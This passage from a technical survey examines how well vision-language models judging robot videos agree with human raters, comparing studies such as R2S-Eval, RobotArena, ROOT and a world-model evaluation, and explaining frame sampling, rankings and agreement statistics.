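A second trained video judge shows a weaker link. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model on videos of 45 Meta-World tasks and tested it on five others. The model also uses eight frames per video, but scores each video separately. Its labels matched scripted ones on 97.4% of pairs. The pairs may have been easy, since the researchers first sorted the trajectories into two groups and drew one from each. An older image model, R3M, matched the scripted labels on 98% of pairs for two of the tasks. Liu and colleagues varied the training data, the penalties and the wording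 of instructions, but not the number of frames.

With one training method, policies trained on VLP's labels succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for scripted labels. The researchers suspect that the built-in rewards behind the scripted labels describe some tasks badly. But on Faucet Close, where VLP's labels matched the scripted ones on every pair, the policies trained on them succeeded only 51% of the time. CLIP's labels matched on 38% of pairs, and policies trained on those succeeded 60% of the time. Results varied too much between runs to show that CLIP's labels were better, but matching the scripted labels more closely brought no advantage on that task.

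## Video judges checked against human raters

Several recent systems that use VLMs to judge robot videos also collect people's judgements. *R2S-Eval*, from September 2026, compares attempts at the same task by different robot policies. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, have a VLM score how far a robot has got with its task. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, have VLMs rate how simulated robots walk and crawl. Wu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models*, use VLMs to judge computer-generated robot videos. (They are a different team from Wu, Zhang and Brandão, who compared path layouts.)

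Only Jangir and colleagues report how changing the input affected agreement with people. The other three studies can show that a VLM given one format agrees with people to some degree, but not that this format works better than another.

| Study | What the judge gets | What people did | Agreement | Did the format vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R2S-Eval* | Full video at 10 frames a second, which it turns into text, then two texts to compare | Three annotators chose between videos in 200 pairs in each of two settings | 82.9% of pairs in one setting, about 91% in the other | No |
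| Jangir and colleagues | Ordered frames with object and robot states | Crowdworkers made 8,749 paired comparisons; people also gave progress scores | Same ranking of six policies | Yes, tested against the progress scores |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues | Video from three cameras with facts from the simulator | Raters chose between videos for three tasks; the text gives no total | No figure for single pairs | No |
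| Wu and colleagues | 16 frames from each video | Majority choice on 80 pairs | 66–73%, or 73–78% with a revised procedure | Slightly, with no separate agreement figure |

### Comparing two descriptions instead of two videos

The VLM in *R2S-Eval* describes each video without seeing the other, then chooses between them by comparing the descriptions. These cover smoothness, continuity, task success and visible signs of force. The VLM in RL-VLM-F, by contrast, saw both images together.

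If one robot pauses for half a second before grasping a cup and another pauses for two seconds, the VLM might write "short pause" both times, and the pauses would then be indistinguishable in the second query. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore objects that the robot doesn't touch, so a description could leave out a glass that the arm nearly hit.

The researchers tested eight open VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters in two settings. One was LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The other was a simulation built to match a real two-armed robot doing seven tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks. The reference label for each pair was the majority choice of the three annotators.

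On LIBERO, the VLMs matched the majority on an average of 82.9% of pairs, with scores ranging from 78.0% to 87.0%. In the other setting, the paper reports an average of 91.9%, but its eight individual scores, which range from 88.5% to 93.0%, average 90.9%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points for the LIBERO average and 4 points for the other.

The three annotators all made the same choice on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the tabletop pairs, and split two to one on the rest. An individual annotator therefore matched the majority about 93% of the time in both settings. This slightly overstates their agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. The VLMs came close to 93% in the tabletop setting but not on LIBERO.

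The result reflects more than success detection, because only 67 of the 200 pairs in each setting put a success against a failure. The rest compared two successes or two failures. A judge that detected success perfectly but guessed on the others would match the majority on about 67% of all pairs. To reach 82.9%, a VLM would have to match it on at least 74% of the pairs with the same outcome. The VLMs evidently picked up some differences in quality too. In one published example, both robots put a packet of cream cheese in a basket, and the VLM preferred the one that grasped it on the first attempt.

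The annotators received almost the same instructions as the VLMs, including the four criteria. The test therefore measures whether a VLM applies the researchers' criteria as people do. People using their own criteria might choose differently, for example because they cared about the glass.

The researchers never had the VLMs compare two videos directly, so the results don't show whether writing descriptions helped. GPT-4's better results with written descriptions of social scenes don't show this either, because a person wrote those descriptions. The researchers could test it without new labels by giving the same VLMs the same 200 pairs as videos. They swapped the order of the two descriptions, and the VLMs' choice stayed the same in 91.5% of cases. But they reused the original descriptions, so this test checks only the final comparison.

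Jangir and colleagues had human raters describe each robot's attempt before choosing, and report that requiring a written explanation made the choices more accurate. Writing may have made people watch more carefully. The raters could also rewatch the videos before choosing, which the VLM in *R2S-Eval* cannot do.

### Video frames with and without state readings

*RobotArena ∞* tests policies in simulated copies of scenes from real robot videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the frames in order, readings of where the robot and the objects are, and the starting state as an example of zero progress. It gives each frame a progress score from 0 to 100, and the attempt's score is the average over the last 30% of frames.

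Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one misread frame. But a spill by the robot halfway through affects the result only if Gemini keeps the later scores low because of it. The prompt instructs Gemini to lower the score when the robot undoes earlier progress or badly damages something.

The human raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They watched two attempts side by side and said which robot did better or whether they tied. To qualify, they had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. The researchers dropped the ties and used the Bradley-Terry model to rank six policies from the remaining choices. Gemini scored progress instead of comparing attempts, but its scores put the policies in the same order. Six policies can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

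Gemini's average scores and people's choices led to the same conclusion about these policies. The researchers don't compare the two on individual pairs, so the match doesn't show how often Gemini would prefer the same attempt as a person. The 8,749 comparisons also cover only one of the three groups of environments. In another group, a policy called Octo earned a high score by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the object happened to be. The crowdworkers didn't judge that group, so it's unclear whether people would have rated Octo as highly.

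A separate test compared Gemini's progress scores with people's scores under four inputs: images only, robot state only, object state only, and both kinds of state. Gemini's scores rose with people's in all four, and agreement was closer when Gemini had state readings, especially both kinds. This is direct evidence that the input can change a judge's agreement with people on robot tasks. The paper presents the results as scatter plots and gives no correlations in its text, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The labels also don't make clear whether Gemini still received images in the three conditions with state readings, so the closer agreement could come from adding readings to the images or from replacing the images with them.

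The readings probably help because they give exact positions, which images lack. People didn't need these numbers to give their scores, so the improvement may reflect Gemini's perception more than its judgement.

In the PRIMT experiments, giving GPT-4o state text and keyframes in one query led to poor policies. The two results don't conflict, because the PRIMT experiments measured how well robots performed after training and used an older model.

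### How a ranking can survive many wrong labels

A judge can disagree with people on many pairs of videos and still rank the policies correctly. Suppose people compare three policies, A, B and C, two at a time, using 100 pairs of attempts for each comparison. The table shows how many pairs each policy wins, according to people and two imaginary judges.

| Pairing | People | Judge with random errors | Judge that favours slow movement |
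|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80 to 20 | 62 to 38 | 80 to 20 |
| B against C | 80 to 20 | 62 to 38 | 45 to 55 |
| A against C | 90 to 10 | 66 to 34 | 90 to 10 |
| Labels that differ from people's | | 90 of 300 | 35 of 300 |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, B |

The judge with random errors gets 30% of the pairs in every row wrong. In the first row, it switches 24 of A's 80 wins to B and 6 of B's 20 wins to A, which leaves A with 62. Every margin shrinks, but the order of the policies stays the same. The other judge agrees with people on 88% of pairs but ranks B and C in the wrong order. All 35 of its errors are pairs in which people chose B and it chose C, which moves slowly.

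The number of comparisons also matters. If a judge prefers the better policy's attempt 62% of the time, that policy will fail to come out ahead about a third of the time with ten comparisons, but only about 1% of the time with 100. More comparisons would not correct the bias of the judge that favours slow movement.

*R2S-Eval* relies on this averaging, with up to 2,000 comparisons for each of the 15 pairings of six policies. It fits a Bradley-Terry strength to each policy. On LIBERO, the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B gave its top policy a strength of 20.53 and its bottom policy 11.62. The chance that it prefers an attempt by the top policy is therefore

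20.53 / (20.53 + 11.62) = 0.64

Some of the other 36% may be correct, since a weak policy sometimes makes the better attempt. Across 2,000 comparisons, a 64% share is clearly different from an even split. The second-placed policy had a strength of 20.32, which gives the top policy a 50.3% share against it. That differs from an even split by much less than the margin of error of about 2 points.

In *R2S-Eval*, the VLMs' rankings of policies were compared with the policies' success rates, not with rankings by people. The average Spearman correlation was 0.823 on LIBERO and 0.957 in the tabletop setting. The tabletop success rates came from the real robot, where three policies succeeded in 54 to 66% of attempts and the other three in 2 to 7%, so the strong group was easy to separate from the weak one. Six of the eight VLMs scored 0.943 there, meaning they swapped two adjacent policies in the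 ranking of six, and the other two matched the reference ranking exactly.

Success rates are also an odd reference for a system meant to detect quality that they don't measure. On LIBERO, the VLMs scored the policy π0.5 above another, X-VLA, although X-VLA succeeded slightly more often. The researchers take this as a sign that π0.5 moved better. A ranking based on people's choices could test that explanation, but the researchers compare the VLM rankings only with success rates.

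Preference-based reinforcement learning also needs more than a good ranking of policies, because a reward model has to score individual stretches of behaviour. Ranking six policies takes only an average score for each. If a judge confuses near misses with grasps, the error might affect all six policies equally and leave their order unchanged, but a robot trained on the judge's labels could still learn to stop just short of the handle.

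### Rating how a robot walks

*ROOT* uses language models to write reward programs for movements that are hard to define, such as making a four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab. It trains a policy with each program, and a VLM reviews video of the result and suggests fixes. Three other VLMs then rate the final policies from 1 to 5 on posture and limb coordination. Their input is views of each attempt from the left, right and above, plus simulator data on whether the robot fell or flipped over.

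For three of the seven tasks, people watched a video from *ROOT* and one from a competing method, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better matched the requested movement. Excluding ties, they preferred *ROOT* in 51 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. With 100 comparisons, 63% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, and 51% would be almost no evidence of a preference.

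The VLMs also rated *ROOT* highest, with an average of 4.14 across all seven tasks against 3.56 for the best competitor. But Sadikoglu and colleagues don't check whether the VLMs and the people preferred the same video in each pair. The VLMs also received facts from the simulator that the human raters didn't.

Some of the VLM ratings look far too high. A competing method called LAPP received 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, but scored 0% on a measure calculated from the simulator. Sadikoglu and colleagues warn that VLM scores alone can't establish correct coordination. However, the simulator measure multiplies separate scores for survival, speed, foot contact and smoothness, so a robot that trotted correctly but far too slowly could also score close to zero. Human raters didn't judge trotting, so their ratings can't show whether the legs moved correctly.

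The simulator's measure also conflicted with people's overall preference for *ROOT* on the crab crawl. *ROOT* scored 47.7% on foot contact, while a method called Text2Reward scored 65.2%. But the human figure combines all the competing methods, so people may still have preferred Text2Reward's crawl to *ROOT*'s.

When the researchers removed the video feedback from a version of *ROOT* that kept no record of earlier attempts, the average rating on three tasks fell from 2.80 to 1.84. The test compared video feedback with no visual feedback, and the ratings came from VLMs.

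### What sixteen frames can miss

Wu and colleagues study world models, neural networks that predict what a camera would see if a robot carried out a list of commands. They compared a model that keeps everything it has generated in memory with one that keeps only the opening scene and the most recent steps. GPT-5.5 and two smaller open VLMs judged the predicted videos. The judges saw 16 frames from one video at a time, along with the robot's instruction, and scored interaction quality, instruction following, task progress and natural motion from 1 to 10.

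On 80 pairs, the majority of human raters preferred the shorter memory in 42, the full memory in 24, and neither in 14. The VLMs matched these verdicts on 66.3 to 72.5% of pairs, with ties counted as a third possible answer. A judge that always chose the shorter memory would have matched 52.5%. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

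Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its own mix of answers but gave them in random order. For GPT-5.5, the observed agreement was 0.725 and the chance agreement works out at 0.427, so κ is 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Wu and colleagues warn that sparsely sampled frames can miss brief errors and late completion, particularly in longer videos. In the longest video, which has 113 frames, the method takes every seventh frame, starting with the first, and leaves out the last seven. An error that lasts six frames can fall entirely between two samples, and a task that the robot completes at the very end can look unfinished. In a typical video of 42 frames, the samples are only two or three frames apart. Wu and colleagues also point out that the three judges saw the same frames, so they may make the same mistakes and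 don't count as three independent confirmations.

When the researchers added the last frame, GPT-5.5's totals for the shorter memory went from 49 wins, 7 ties and 24 losses to 48 wins, 9 ties and 23 losses. They don't report whether the new verdicts matched people's more often. A larger revision added the last frame, allowed equal scores, removed guidance on which scores to use and halved a penalty for motionless robots. Agreement rose to between 72.5% and 77.5%, with each judge matching people on four to five more pairs. The last frame may have contributed, but allowing equal scores could explain much of the change, since the original prompt had discouraged ties and the VLMs had given fewer than people did.

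In every version of the test, all three VLMs preferred the shorter memory overall, as people did. But with the original procedure, they disagreed with people on 22 to 27 of the 80 pairs.

*VGI-Bench* (2026) tests video generators on several kinds of problem. Its VLM judge agreed with people least on physical manipulation, and the paper suggests this is because sampled frames miss small details of contact. That is plausible, but the kinds of problem differ in other ways too. Puzzles, where agreement was highest, have explicit rules that make an answer easy to check.

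### Why agreement figures from different studies don't rank formats

*OSCAR* (2026) gave GPT-5 32 frames from each of 100 real robot recordings, half of them successes, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The answers matched human labels on 78 clips. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) gave its judge the initial frame and eight others from each video, and the judge put 87.6% of video pairs in the same order as human annotations. These figures can't show whether nine frames work better than 32, because the *RoboAlign-R1* judge was specially trained and compared videos on a graded scale, while GPT-5 had no such training and answered yes or no. *RoboAlign-R1* also tested eight other VLMs, but all with the same nine frames, so its results compare models, not formats. Its 1,225 pairs come from only 50 videos, so the percentage is less precise than it would be with 1,225 independent pairs.

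Changing only the question can considerably change how well an AI judge agrees with people. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026) had people and a VLM rate generated videos of hands manipulating objects on five criteria. Across the same 86 videos, which the researchers had not used to develop the VLM's scoring guide, the correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.63 depending on the criterion.

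Prompt wording mattered less in *RoboWorM* (2026), which compared VLM judges with human labels of how realistically robots moved in generated videos. Asking a VLM to reason step by step changed its average Spearman correlation with the human labels by less than 0.03.
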